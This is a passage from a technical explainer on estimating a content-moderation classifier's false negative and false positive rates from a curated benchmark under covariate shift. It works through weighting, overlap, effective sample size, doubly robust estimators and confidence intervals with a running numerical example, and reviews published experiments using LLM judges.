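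The company can partly check its weights without live labels. The weights should average about 1 over the benchmark, and the weighted benchmark should have the same flag rate as the traffic. In the example, the correct weights give a flag rate of 0.41%, which matches the logs. With 2.5 in place of 4.9, the weights average 0.52 and the weighted flag rate is 0.70%, so both checks would fail. Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because weights can match the flag rate and still be wrong for the quiet harmful texts that determine the FNR.

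### Overlap, and why rich features destroy it

Without overlap, the density ratio is infinite for some live texts, and no weight can make up for their absence from the benchmark. Overlap can also fail in practice even when it holds in principle. Hines and Miles describe regions with many observations from one data set and few or none from the other, a problem some researchers call a density chasm.

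Medical statisticians who compare treated patients with untreated ones face the same tension between rich features and overlap. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that measuring more characteristics usually makes it more plausible that the groups are comparable once matched. But it also makes the treatment easier to predict, so it is less plausible that every patient has a match.

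Many small differences between live and benchmark texts can combine to produce very large weights. Suppose texts have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 55% of live texts and 45% of benchmark texts. A typical live text then has a weight of about 7. With 1,000 such features, the typical weight is about 500 million.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that overlap is a restrictive condition when there are many features. If the weights stay within fixed limits however many features there are, the features' total information about a text's source also has a fixed limit. The average amount each feature adds to the ones before it must then shrink towards zero as the number of features grows. There can still be many features if they mostly repeat one another, as the numbers in an embedding partly do.

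A related result lets the company use a source classifier's accuracy to check for large weights. If no text is more than B times as common in the traffic as in the benchmark, no source classifier can be right more than 1 − 1/(2B) of the time on an equal mix of the two. D'Amour and colleagues prove a version with limits in both directions, but the company only needs live texts to have counterparts in the benchmark, because texts that are more common in the benchmark just get small weights. In the example, the largest weight is 4.9, so the limit is 89.8%, and the best possible source classifier reaches 89%. If a source classifier were right 99% of the time on new texts, some weights would have to be at least 50. Low accuracy would be less informative, because another source classifier might be more accurate.

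Long texts have the same problem if their exact wording is the feature. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) simulated two sources of text with somewhat different word frequencies and defined a region containing 90% of the second source's texts. At 25 words, more than 80% of the first source's texts fell inside the region. At 400 words, fewer than 1% did, unless the word frequencies were very similar.

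Adaptation can be hard even with good overlap if texts rarely repeat. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies a learner that has labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another, under covariate shift. Suppose no text is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, and the learner knows a small set of rules that includes a perfect one for the target. In the worst case, it still needs a total sample that grows with the square root of the number of possible texts, as stated in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012). To get an error below 10% with 90% confidence, it would need about 810,000 texts if they had 40 yes-or-no features, and hundreds of trillions if they had 100. The square root is roughly the sample size at which the same text starts to appear twice. If no texts repeat and we can't assume that similar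 texts have similar labels, a benchmark label gives no information about a live text.

The theorem is about training a classifier, and estimating an error rate can be much easier. If the company knew the weights and none exceeded 2, a weighted estimate of prevalence would need only about twice as many labels as a random sample of the traffic, regardless of the number of features. The hard part is learning the weights, and Ben-David notes that learning the ratio at every point may take an unrealistically large sample from the target.

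If similar texts have similar labels, the problem is solvable, but it can still take a lot of data. Ben-David gives an error bound for copying each target item's label from its nearest labelled neighbour. With 15 dimensions, halving the part of that bound that depends on sample size takes 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as many labels. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer labels may be enough on real data.

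If curators sampled the benchmark from past traffic at rates that depended only on the kind of text, the density ratio also depends only on the kind, however rich the embedding is. D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that when selection depends on a summary of the features, overlap in the summary is enough. If the curators recorded their sampling rates and the traffic has not changed since, the company doesn't have to estimate the weights.

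### Effective sample size

Uneven weights waste data. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which equals the number of texts when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single text has nearly all the weight. With 100 features as described above, a benchmark of 5,000 texts would have an effective size of about 95, and with 200 features about 2.

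In the example, the weights add up to 5,000 and their squares to about 24,014, so the effective size is 1,041. Nearly all of it comes from the 1,000 ordinary texts. Even if the benchmark were as good as 1,041 labelled texts drawn at random from the traffic, it would be a poor basis for an FNR, because such a sample would contain about three harmful texts.

The effective size also doesn't show where the harmful texts are, because it depends on the features and not on the labels. The expected number of harmful ordinary texts in the benchmark is only 0.5, so there is a 61% chance that it contains none. If the other counts are as expected, the estimated FNR is then 2.2 / 12.5, or 17.6%. If the benchmark contains one and the classifier misses it, that text adds 4.9 to both sums and the estimate is 7.1 / 17.4, or 40.8%. The true rate is 29.5%, and the effective size is 1,041 in both cases.

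The usual standard error is no safer, because it is much smaller when the data lack the most important kind of text, a harmful ordinary one. Without any such text, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 21%, well below the true rate. With one, the standard error is 16.7 points and the interval is about 8% to 74%. Calculating the effective size from harmful texts alone is even more misleading, because it makes the data look more precise without the ordinary text, with an effective size of 644 compared with 12 when that text is included.

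Smoothing the weights raises the effective size without adding any information. If the company set every weight to 1, the effective size would be the full 5,000 and the estimated FNR would be the benchmark's 7.1%. Landesberg and Narayan used smoothing to raise their effective size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of language models correctly, about the same as guessing.

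### A lower bound on the standard error

Landesberg and Narayan explain this failure with a bound that depends on how well the labelled data cover the part of the target that matters. They wanted to judge a new language model from logged answers by an old one. The old model's answers correspond to the benchmark here and the new model's to the traffic. For any region of the feature space, the standard error of a weighted average satisfies

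standard error ≥ σ × (α / √(βn)) × √(1 + χ²)

Here n is the number of benchmark texts, α is the region's share of the traffic and β its share of the benchmark, so βn is the expected number of benchmark texts in the region. The bound is high when the region has a large share of the traffic (large α) but few benchmark texts (small βn). The term χ² measures how uneven the weights are within the region, and is zero when they are all equal. The term σ² is the smallest variance that the outcome has at any point in the region once the features are known, so it represents noise that the features cannot explain.

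The bound is easiest to apply to the share of all traffic that is both harmful and missed, which is the FNR's numerator. In the example this share is 0.088%. If the region is ordinary texts, α is 0.98, βn is 1,000 and χ² is zero. An ordinary text is harmful and missed with probability 0.045%, so σ is about 0.021. The standard error is then at least 0.066 percentage points, or three quarters of the share. The company would need about 56,000 ordinary texts in the benchmark to lower this bound to a tenth of the share. Adding sensitive or overt texts would not lower it.

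The effective sample size within the region is βn / (1 + χ²). It is what limits precision, and it can be low even when the overall effective sample size is high.

The bound becomes uninformative when the features determine the label. Its proof splits the variance of the weighted outcome into the noise left when the features are held fixed and the variation across different features, then drops the second part. If σ is zero, the bound only guarantees that the standard error is at least zero. Moderation labels come close to this case when the features include the full text. Since σ is a minimum over the region, even a small group of texts whose features fully determine their labels can reduce it to zero.

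The real error can remain even when the bound falls to zero. Suppose the company found a feature that perfectly separated harmful ordinary texts from harmless ones. With ordinary texts as the region, the bound would fall from 0.066 percentage points to zero. But the benchmark would still have a 61% chance of containing no harmful ordinary text, and in that case the estimated FNR would still be 17.6%.

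*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) covers the case without noise. If a share 2ε of the target has weights of at least B, estimating an average over the target to within ε takes on the order of B / ε labelled samples, even if the weights are known exactly. The proof compares an outcome that is always 0 with one that is 1 in the high-weight region and 0 elsewhere. Their averages over the target differ by 2ε, but at most a share 2ε / B of the labelled data falls in that region, so a smaller sample probably contains no points where the two outcomes differ.

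The same calculation applies to harmful texts. A group making up 0.1% of the example traffic could contain a third of all harmful texts. If the group's weight were 100, it would make up 0.001% of the benchmark, and a benchmark of 5,000 texts would have a 95% chance of containing none of the group's texts.

### Clipping weights and dropping traffic

Analysts often clip large weights, replacing every weight above a cap with the cap. This stops one text from dominating the estimate, but the estimate then converges to the FNR of a different mix of texts, in which the kinds with large weights are rarer than in the real traffic.

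| Cap on the weights | Ordinary texts in the implied mix | FNR of the implied mix | Estimate if the benchmark contains one harmful ordinary text and the classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 95% | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| 0.005 | 20% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

As the cap falls, the estimate depends less on the single ordinary text, but it moves towards the benchmark's own rate. A larger benchmark would not fix this, since with a cap of 2 even unlimited labels would give 23.0%. The error is also dangerous in this example, because clipping reduces the largest weights, which belong to the texts in which the classifier misses most of the harm, so the estimated miss rate is too low.

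Landesberg and Narayan use a different safeguard, which shrinks all weights towards 1 when their variation exceeds a cap. The weighted benchmark then resembles a blend of the traffic and the original benchmark. The blend's FNR can be very different from the traffic's, since harm is over a hundred times as common in the example benchmark as in the traffic. An equal blend has an FNR of 7.3%, barely different from the benchmark's. When the width of the interval is sensitive to the cap, Landesberg and Narayan advise showing how the results change with it. Chernozhukov and colleagues clip the weights only in their variance formula. Their estimate uses the unclipped weights, so it still refers to the real traffic.

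The company could instead drop the live texts that the benchmark doesn't cover and report an error rate for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues point out that with many features this may discard most of the data. If a source classifier is right 99% of the time on an equal mix, and the company keeps only texts with at least a 10% probability of coming from each source, it can keep at most a tenth of the mix. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information from the features, as long as what remains still makes the two groups comparable.

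Dropping texts leaves the FNR unchanged only if the classifier misses the same share of harm among the dropped texts as among the others. In the example, it misses 90% of the harm in ordinary texts. Without them, the FNR is 440 / 2,500, or 17.6%. The weighted estimator gives the same figure when no harmful ordinary text turns up. That figure is correct for sensitive and overt texts, which contain 84% of the harm but make up 2% of the traffic.

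## The doubly robust estimator, step by step

The weighted estimator counts only the harmful texts in the benchmark. A company can instead fit a label model, which uses a text's features to predict the chance that it is harmful, and apply it to every live text. The doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and corrects them with the weighted benchmark.

### The label model alone

The company fits the label model on the benchmark and puts its predictions into the covariate-shift formula, so m(X) is now the predicted chance of harm instead of the true one. The estimated FNR is still the sum of m(X) over unflagged live texts divided by its sum over all live texts. This estimate needs no weights, and with a million live texts the traffic adds very little sampling error. But an error that the model repeats on many similar texts does not average out, and when harm is rare, even a tiny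 error of this kind can greatly distort the estimate.

Suppose the model in the example predicts harm in 0.3% of ordinary texts, when the true rate is 0.05%. In every million live texts, it predicts 2,940 harmful ordinary texts, 2,646 of them unflagged, when the true numbers are 490 and 441. Even if its predictions for sensitive and overt texts are exactly right, the totals come to 3,086 missed texts out of 5,440 harmful ones, and the estimated FNR is 56.7% instead of 29.5%. The estimate would be 17.6% if the model predicted no harm in ordinary texts, and 75% if it predicted harm in 1% of them.

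The company would struggle to notice the error on the benchmark, because there it raises the predicted number of harmful texts only from 1,700.5 to 1,703. Many fitting methods also pull extreme predictions towards the average of the training data. In the benchmark 34% of texts are harmful, so these methods raise the predictions for ordinary texts.

The same faulty model affects the FPR far less. It gives 0.18%, close to the true 0.20%, because an error of 2,450 texts hardly changes a denominator of 997,010 harmless texts.

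### Correcting the predictions with the benchmark

The company can compute the model's error on each benchmark text as a residual, Y − m(X), which is positive if the text is harmful and negative if it is harmless. It can't do this for live texts because they have no labels. But the weights make the benchmark resemble the traffic, so the weighted average residual on the benchmark estimates the model's average error on the traffic. Adding this average to the model's predictions corrects for that error.

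The FNR is a ratio, and the correction goes into the numerator and the denominator separately. Steingrimsson and colleagues give the equivalent formulas for sensitivity and specificity. Let u(X) be 1 for an unflagged text and 0 for a flagged one, and let w(X) be the density ratio. Then

missed = (average of u(X) × m(X) over the traffic) + (average of w(X) × u(X) × (Y − m(X)) over the benchmark)

harmful = (average of m(X) over the traffic) + (average of w(X) × (Y − m(X)) over the benchmark)

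FNR = missed / harmful

For the FPR, let f(X) = 1 − u(X), so that f(X) is 1 for a flagged text:

wrongly flagged = (average of f(X) × (1 − m(X)) over the traffic) + (average of w(X) × f(X) × (m(X) − Y) over the benchmark)

FPR = wrongly flagged / (1 − harmful)

In the example, the faulty model predicts 3 harmful texts among the benchmark's 1,000 ordinary ones, 2.7 of them unflagged. The expected true numbers are 0.5 and 0.45, so the residuals add up to −2.5 for all ordinary texts and −2.25 for the unflagged ones. With the correct weight of 4.9, each ordinary benchmark text stands for 980 of every million live texts, so the corrections are −2,450 and −2,205. If the company had set the weight at half its correct value, both corrections would be half as large.

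| Per million live texts | Missed harmful texts | All harmful texts | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label model alone | 3,086 | 5,440 | 56.7% |
| Corrected with the right weights | 881 | 2,990 | 29.5% |
| Corrected with half the weight on ordinary texts | 1,983.5 | 4,215 | 47.1% |

The estimator recovers the true rate despite the faulty label model when the weights are correct, but with the halved weight it removes only half of the model's error from each sum.

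In medicine the adjustment can be just as large. Steingrimsson and colleagues used two lung cancer screening trials to estimate how well a risk model would work for everyone in the United States who met one trial's entry criteria. For that population they had only the characteristics of 219 people in a national health survey, who represented about 8.5 million. Among trial participants with known outcomes, the risk model missed 38.7% of those who developed lung cancer within six years (the FNR), and its FPR was 32.7%. The doubly robust estimates for the wider population were an FNR of 15.9% and an FPR of 59.2%. The label model alone and the weights alone gave FNRs of 15.8% and 16.6%. This agreement suggests that the choice of model mattered little, but the survey had no outcomes to check the estimates against.

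### Why one correct model is enough

The proof takes a few lines. Write w₀ and m₀ for the true density ratio and the true chance of harm, and ŵ and m̂ for the fitted versions. With large samples, the sum called "harmful" above is

(average of m̂ over the traffic) + (average of ŵ × (Y − m̂) over the benchmark)

By the definition of the density ratio, the average of m̂ over the traffic equals the average of w₀ × m̂ over the benchmark. Among benchmark texts with the same features, Y averages m₀, so m₀ can replace Y in the correction. Under covariate shift, the true prevalence in the traffic is the benchmark average of w₀ × m₀. Subtracting it from the estimate leaves

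bias = benchmark average of (w₀m̂ + ŵm₀ − ŵm̂ − w₀m₀)

= benchmark average of (w₀ − ŵ) × (m̂ − m₀)

If the weights are correct, the first factor is zero for every text, and if the label model is correct, the second factor is zero for every text, so the bias disappears in either case. The same argument works for "missed", with u(X) multiplying every term, so both sums and their ratio are correct.

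The proof relies on the covariate-shift assumption when it applies m₀, the chance of harm in the benchmark, to the traffic. Double robustness therefore protects the company against a badly fitted model but not against a false assumption. When curators balance the sensitive texts so that half are harmful, the doubly robust estimator converges to the same wrong FNR of 65.6% as the simple covariate-shift calculation, even if both models fit perfectly. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) tested a doubly robust estimator of a prediction model's average error in simulations. The more the relation between features and outcomes differed between source and target, the more biased the estimator became, as did every alternative they tried.

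### When both models are wrong

In practice neither model is exactly right, and the bias in each sum is the average product of their errors. In the example, the weight for ordinary texts is too low by 2.45 and their predicted chance of harm is too high by 0.0025. Ordinary texts make up a fifth of the benchmark, so the bias is 0.2 × 2.45 × 0.0025 = 0.001225, or 1,225 harmful texts per million. This is the difference between the 4,215 in the table and the true 2,990.

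This bias is 41% of the true prevalence that the company is trying to estimate. The product of two errors is usually small, but the prevalence is only 0.00299. The sign also matters, because the correction overshoots if the label model's predictions of harm and the weights are both too high.

| Weight on ordinary texts | FNR from weights alone | Doubly robust FNR, label model correct | Doubly robust FNR, label model six times too high |
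|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 (half the correct weight) | 24.1% | 29.5% | 47.1% |
| 4.9 (correct) | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 6.37 (30% too high) | 32.3% | 29.5% | 9.7% |
| 9.8 (double) | 38.0% | 29.5% | −245% |

The company can tell that something is wrong when the estimated FNR is negative, but an estimate of 9.7% looks reasonable and would lead the company to believe that the classifier misses a third as much harm as it really does. To keep the bias below one percentage point with this label model, the company would need to set the ordinary texts' weight within about 2% of its correct value.

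Morrison and colleagues, who developed a doubly robust estimator for a model's average loss, point out that it includes both simpler estimators as special cases. It becomes the weighted estimator when the label model always predicts zero, and the label-model estimator when all the weights are zero. For a single kind of text, adding a label model therefore reduces the weighted estimator's bias only if the model's prediction is between zero and twice the true chance of harm. Adding the weighted correction reduces the label-model estimator's bias only if the weight is between zero and twice its correct value.

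To beat a model that predicts no harm anywhere, the label model's prediction for ordinary texts has to lie between 0% and 0.1%. This is hard when only one text in 2,000 is harmful, but a label model that clearly succeeds is valuable. If it predicted 0.06% for ordinary texts, which is only a fifth too high, the doubly robust estimator would give 30.4% even with half the correct weight. The label model alone would give 31.4%, and the weights alone 24.1%.

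### Cross-fitting and the rate condition

The correction works only if the residuals reflect the label model's errors. A very flexible model can memorise the benchmark's labels, which makes every residual zero, and therefore the correction too, however badly the model does on new texts. The standard remedy is cross-fitting. The company divides the benchmark and the traffic sample into, say, five parts each. It sets aside one part of each, fits the label model and the weights on the rest, and calculates predictions and residuals on the parts it set aside. It repeats this for each part in turn, then combines the results into the two sums.

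Each text's residual then comes from a model that was not trained on that text's label. Near-copies should stay in the same part, because separating them can defeat this precaution. In a benchmark like Tuzhykov's, a harmful message and the harmless version made from it belong together. Morrison and colleagues note that simple models such as logistic regression do not need sample splitting in theory, because they are not flexible enough to cause the problem.

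The product of errors remains after cross-fitting. If one model is correct, the estimate still converges to the true rate as the sample grows, but its confidence interval may not be valid. The interval accounts only for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of n texts. If the product of errors shrinks more slowly, the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks.

Ulichney and Coston prove that the standard interval is valid in large samples if each fitted model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) and some technical conditions hold. The exponent is −1/4 because an error that shrinks at exactly that rate halves when the sample grows sixteenfold, so the product of two such errors falls to a quarter, as does the sampling error. If both errors shrink faster, their product eventually becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. A label model that improves quickly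 can also make up for weights that improve slowly, and vice versa.

This is a large advantage over the label-model and weighted estimators, which, as Morrison and colleagues explain, inherit the convergence rate of the one model they use. Flexible machine-learning methods usually converge more slowly than 1/√n, so with them, the usual intervals around either estimator are invalid. The doubly robust estimator can use such methods, for example generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve for each feature.

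The condition is harder to meet with rich embeddings. Ben-David's bound for copying labels from the nearest neighbour in 15 dimensions includes a term that shrinks like n^(−1/16), far more slowly than required. A method can do much better only if it exploits extra structure, such as a few features that determine most of the risk. The condition also describes only what happens as n grows, so it doesn't limit the error in any one benchmark. For 5,000 texts, 1/√n is 1.4%, nearly five times the share of harmful texts in the example traffic, so an error below 1/√n can still be several times that share.

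Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, prove a finite-sample bound for a related task, training a new predictor for the target population. The bound limits how far the predictor's squared error can exceed the best possible. Its first term is four times the product of the two models' root-mean-square errors, and further terms cover sampling error and the complexity of the predictor. But the constants are large. With 5,000 labelled texts, a million unlabelled ones, weights of at most 4.9 and 95% confidence, one sampling term alone is about 3. The squared error of a predicted probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. The theorem shows how the errors combine, but it doesn't give the company a usable margin of error.

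### A confidence interval for a ratio

The most common interval uses the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line for small changes in its numerator and denominator. Each text then has a contribution to the error of the estimated FNR:

live text: (u(X) − FNR) × m(X) / prevalence

benchmark text: w(X) × (u(X) − FNR) × (Y − m(X)) / prevalence

The company calculates the variance of the contributions within each data set and divides it by the number of texts in that set. It then adds the two results and takes the square root to get the standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

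The FNR is hard to estimate because it requires dividing by prevalence, which in the example multiplies every error by more than 300. Even with correct weights and a correct label model, the standard error is 15.7 percentage points, and an interval centred on the true rate would run from about −1% to 60%. Processing more traffic would not help, because the million live texts alone would give a standard error of only 0.4 points. Ordinary benchmark texts account for 99% of the variance. To reduce the standard error to 5 points, the company would need nearly 11,000 ordinary benchmark texts, of which it would expect only five or six to be harmful.

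The FPR doesn't have this problem because its denominator is close to 1. In the example, its standard error is about 0.02 percentage points, compared with a true rate of 0.20%. The
 benchmark can therefore be used to estimate the FPR fairly well, even though it is hardly any use for estimating the FNR.

A bootstrap interval avoids the straight-line approximation. The company draws a new benchmark and a new traffic sample at random, with replacement, from the ones it has. It refits both models, recalculates the FNR, and repeats the whole process perhaps a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If the original sample was drawn in groups, the resampling has to follow the same grouping. Steingrimsson and colleagues resampled the national health survey according to its sampling design, and a company that samples traffic by user should resample whole users.

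Neither method works well when a handful of harmful texts determine the denominator. If the benchmark contains one harmful ordinary text and the classifier missed it, the estimate is 40.8%, as with weights alone. A bootstrap sample leaves this text out 37% of the time, which gives an estimate of about 17.6%, and includes it twice 18% of the time, which gives about 54%. The bootstrap interval is roughly 15% to 63%, compared with 8% to 74% from the usual standard error. The intervals differ because this one text accounts for 980 of the estimated 3,480 harmful texts per million, which is too large a share for the straight-line approximation behind the usual standard error.

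In the more likely case that the benchmark contains no harmful ordinary text, the label model does not help. When fitted by counting, it predicts zero for ordinary texts, so their residuals are all zero. The estimate and its narrow interval are then the same as with weights alone, and the estimate is still 17.6%. The bootstrap interval is similarly narrow, because resampling can't produce a kind of text that isn't in the data. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate less than 40% of the time.

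Simulations in which the outcome is common do not reveal this problem. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive each observation's contribution to the true- and false-positive rates, which also involves dividing by each class's share. In their simulations with 1,000 labelled observations, the intervals contained the true rates about as often as they should, but the outcome was common, so each denominator was based on hundreds of positive cases. The estimators were nearly unbiased in the simulations of Steingrimsson and colleagues, where about 75% of the target population had the outcome.

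### From missing data to classifier evaluation

Doubly robust estimators come from research on missing data and treatment effects. *Improve Efficiency of Doubly Robust Estimator when Propensity Score is Misspecified* (2023) notes that estimating an average outcome in an unlabelled target population is equivalent to estimating the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it. Researchers do not know what would have happened to those people without the treatment, so they estimate it from untreated people with similar characteristics. The untreated people correspond to the benchmark, and the treated people correspond to the traffic.

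Modern doubly robust methods refine a weighting approach that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published in 1994, according to Kang and Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008). Survey statisticians had already developed estimators with the same property by 1977, using a different approach. In 2005, Bang and Robins recommended using doubly robust estimators routinely because they give an analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences".

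Reddi, Poczos and Smola (2015), in *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction*, applied the idea to training machine-learning models. Weighting removes bias but can greatly increase variance, so they started from a biased estimate with low variance and corrected it. Morrison and colleagues applied the idea to evaluating models, with an estimator for any measure that averages a loss over the target population. The FNR is not such a measure because its denominator is also unknown. The formulas of Steingrimsson and colleagues extend the method to the FNR.

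A company may also want the error rates at every threshold. Plotting the share of harmful texts caught against the FPR as the threshold varies gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features*, estimate this curve with a method called DRAMATIC. It can use more features than there are labelled examples, which requires penalties that bias both fitted models. To reduce the effect of this bias on the estimated error rates, the method adjusts both models for each threshold. The estimates then converge at the usual 1/√n rate even if only one model has the right form, as long as relatively few features matter. Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a genetic risk model for type 2 diabetes, which they transferred between two groups of patients in the same hospital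 system.

DRAMATIC avoids fitting the adjusted models at the extreme left of the ROC curve, where the FPR is close to zero, because the effective sample size there is too small. Moderation classifiers usually have to operate in that region. At the example classifier's FPR of 0.20%, a platform with a billion harmless messages a day would still wrongly flag two million of them.

Ulichney and Coston consider source data in which only some cases have labels. A hospital has a test result only if a clinician ordered the test, and a moderation dataset may have a label only if someone reviewed the text. Their estimator also corrects for this selection, provided that the selection depends only on recorded features. They tested it on patient records from several US hospitals, with simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. It had the smallest bias of the four methods compared in hospitals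 whose patients differed from the source hospital's. The method of Morrison and colleagues, which corrects only for covariate shift, became more biased as labelling depended more strongly on the patients' characteristics.

### Two wrong models

Kang and Schafer challenged the advice to use doubly robust estimators routinely. They agreed that one correct model is enough, but doubted that analysts often have one. They asked what happens when both models are slightly wrong.

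Their simulated population has an average outcome of 210, but only half the people report their outcomes, and the average among them is 200. Four hidden variables determine both the outcome and the chance of responding, and the analyst sees only distorted versions of them. An ordinary regression on the distorted variables looks trustworthy. In one sample of 200 people, it explained 81% of the variance in the outcome, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct model's. The model for the chance of responding also passed the usual checks.

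Weighting alone did badly with these models because some people who responded had a very small estimated chance of responding, which made their weights unreliable. Many of the doubly robust methods that Kang and Schafer tried did better than simple weighting, but none did better than the regression alone. They concluded that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

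*Statistical Science* published several replies alongside the article. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) praised its setting as simple enough to make the main issues clear, and described a long-standing division between statisticians who favour modelling the outcome and those who favour weighting. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2008) attributed the result to the estimated weights in Kang and Schafer's simulation, which vary enormously and make the doubly robust estimates skewed and unstable. They accepted that an analyst may then do better with an outcome model alone, and noted that they had published warnings about highly variable weights since the 1990s.

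The reply only partly answers the objection, because a company with a curated benchmark is likely to have highly variable weights. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, the outcome model was the safer choice. But harm is rare in the example traffic, so a label model that is off by only a quarter of a percentage point can distort the estimate more than a weight that is off by half. Which of the simple estimators is safer depends on the data, and the doubly robust estimator may be worse than the better of the two.

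One possible safeguard against a poor label model is to multiply its contribution by a factor estimated from the data, as Zou and colleagues do. In large samples, the variance is then never higher than with weights alone, even if the predictions are useless. But their estimator works only if each item's chance of receiving a label is known or correctly modelled, so it loses the protection against wrong weights.

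The company can also calculate all three estimates and compare them. With the faulty label model and half the correct weight, they are 56.7%, 24.1% and 47.1%, a clear sign that at least one model is wrong. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence that the models are right, because both models learn from the same benchmark. If the benchmark contains no harmful ordinary text and the label model has learned to predict none, all three estimates are 17.6%.

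## How the estimators have performed on text

Comparing an estimate with a known true rate is a stronger test than comparing the three estimates with each other. For a moderation classifier, this would mean labelling enough random live texts to measure the FNR directly, then checking whether the estimate from the benchmark and the unlabelled traffic matches it. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a doubly robust estimator under a real shift in traffic.

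The closest published experiments estimate the average rating of chatbot answers or predict which of a classifier's verdicts are wrong. The data for a closer test may already exist. Tonneau and colleagues labelled a random sample of tweets for *HateDay*, including about 1,700 hateful tweets. An academic hate speech dataset could serve as the benchmark, although its labels might follow a different definition of hate.

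### Chatbot conversations with a controlled shift

Guerdan and colleagues estimated the average rating that a target population would give a chatbot's answers, using ratings from a different mix of people and conversations. Their label model used an embedding of each conversation, the rater's demographics and a "persona rating", which is the rating a language model gives when it plays a person with those demographics.

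The experiments used three data sets. The first is synthetic, with five yes-or-no features and known weights. The second consists of 1,000 real conversations from PRISM. Users had been asked to raise controversial topics in the labelled conversations but not in the target ones. GPT-5 stood in for human raters, scoring helpfulness from 1 to 100. The third, DICES, has real people's ratings of harm from 1 to 4. Its labelled conversations each contain one type of harm, and its target conversations contain several.

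Guerdan and colleagues varied the size of the shift by mixing target conversations into the labelled data in different proportions. They ran 40 trials in each setting and measured coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average. The table gives coverage averaged over all settings.

| Estimator | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the labelled ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
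| Weights alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Label model alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weight fitted in two parts | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight fitted with the Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Weights alone did worst. On PRISM, their average error was 25 points, compared with 1.3 for the plain average. The formula may partly explain this error, because it divides the weighted sum by the number of ratings. If the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, the estimate is about 30% too low. The weighted FNR divides one weighted sum by another, so this error would cancel.

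The Riesz loss made the most difference on DICES, where the average error fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The better coverage therefore did not come only from wider intervals.

Coverage gets worse as the shift grows. Guerdan and colleagues report that the Riesz version's intervals are valid when the shift is moderate, and that they stay valid up to a larger shift than the alternatives' intervals do. The Riesz version also needs informative persona ratings. On PRISM and DICES, coverage reached 95% when the correlation between persona and human ratings was at least 0.65. GPT-5's ratings on DICES had a correlation of 0.43, although ratings from several real models gave about the same coverage as artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

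Guerdan and colleagues chose a smaller neural network partly because it improved coverage across different sizes of shift. A company could not choose its model this way, because calculating coverage requires knowing the true average.

Estimating an average rating also doesn't require dividing by prevalence, the step that makes an FNR hard to estimate. The lowest average error on PRISM was 0.46 points, about 0.5% of the scale. An error of 0.5 percentage points in prevalence would exceed the prevalence of the example traffic. The error would probably be smaller for rare outcomes, because they vary less, but the experiment did not test any.

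### A calibrated judge applied directly

In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the doubly robust estimator did no better than a simpler method. They generated answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five configurations of a language model: a base model, the same model with a different random seed, a larger model, a version with modified instructions, and one designed to give poor answers. GPT-5 scored the quality of every answer from 0 to 1, and they treated its scores as the truth.

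The estimators had GPT-5's scores for only some of the answers, but GPT-4.1 nano, a judge that cost about a sixteenth as much, scored all of them. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated this cheaper judge by fitting a curve that converts its score and the answer's length into an expected GPT-5 score. Their direct method averages the calibrated scores over a configuration's answers, which corresponds to using the label model alone on live traffic.

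Averaged over sample sizes and numbers of labels, the direct method ranked 94.4% of pairs of configurations correctly, and the doubly robust version 94.1%. Both had typical errors of about 0.026. The doubly robust intervals were wider than necessary and contained the true score 99% of the time, while the direct method's intervals were too narrow and contained it 86% of the time.

Weighting alone failed to rank the configurations, partly because the base model rarely produced answers typical of the others. The weights, which were computed word by word from the probability each model assigned to a whole answer, were also inaccurate. Even the identical copy of the base model had an effective sample size of 26% before smoothing, when it should have been close to 100%. Landesberg and Narayan could not separate the effects of these two problems.

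A company would estimate its weights with a source classifier or the Riesz loss, probably using far fewer features than a whole answer has. Its weights could be better or worse than these, so the failure of these weights is weak evidence of how well the company's would work.

The calibrated judge overestimated the quality of the deliberately poor answers by an average of almost a third of the scale (mean residual −0.31). It had been calibrated on the base model's ordinary answers, and the same score corresponded to lower quality in bad answers written to be confusing. Landesberg and Narayan excluded this configuration from their comparison of errors and coverage, so the comparison does not show whether weighting would have reduced the bias.

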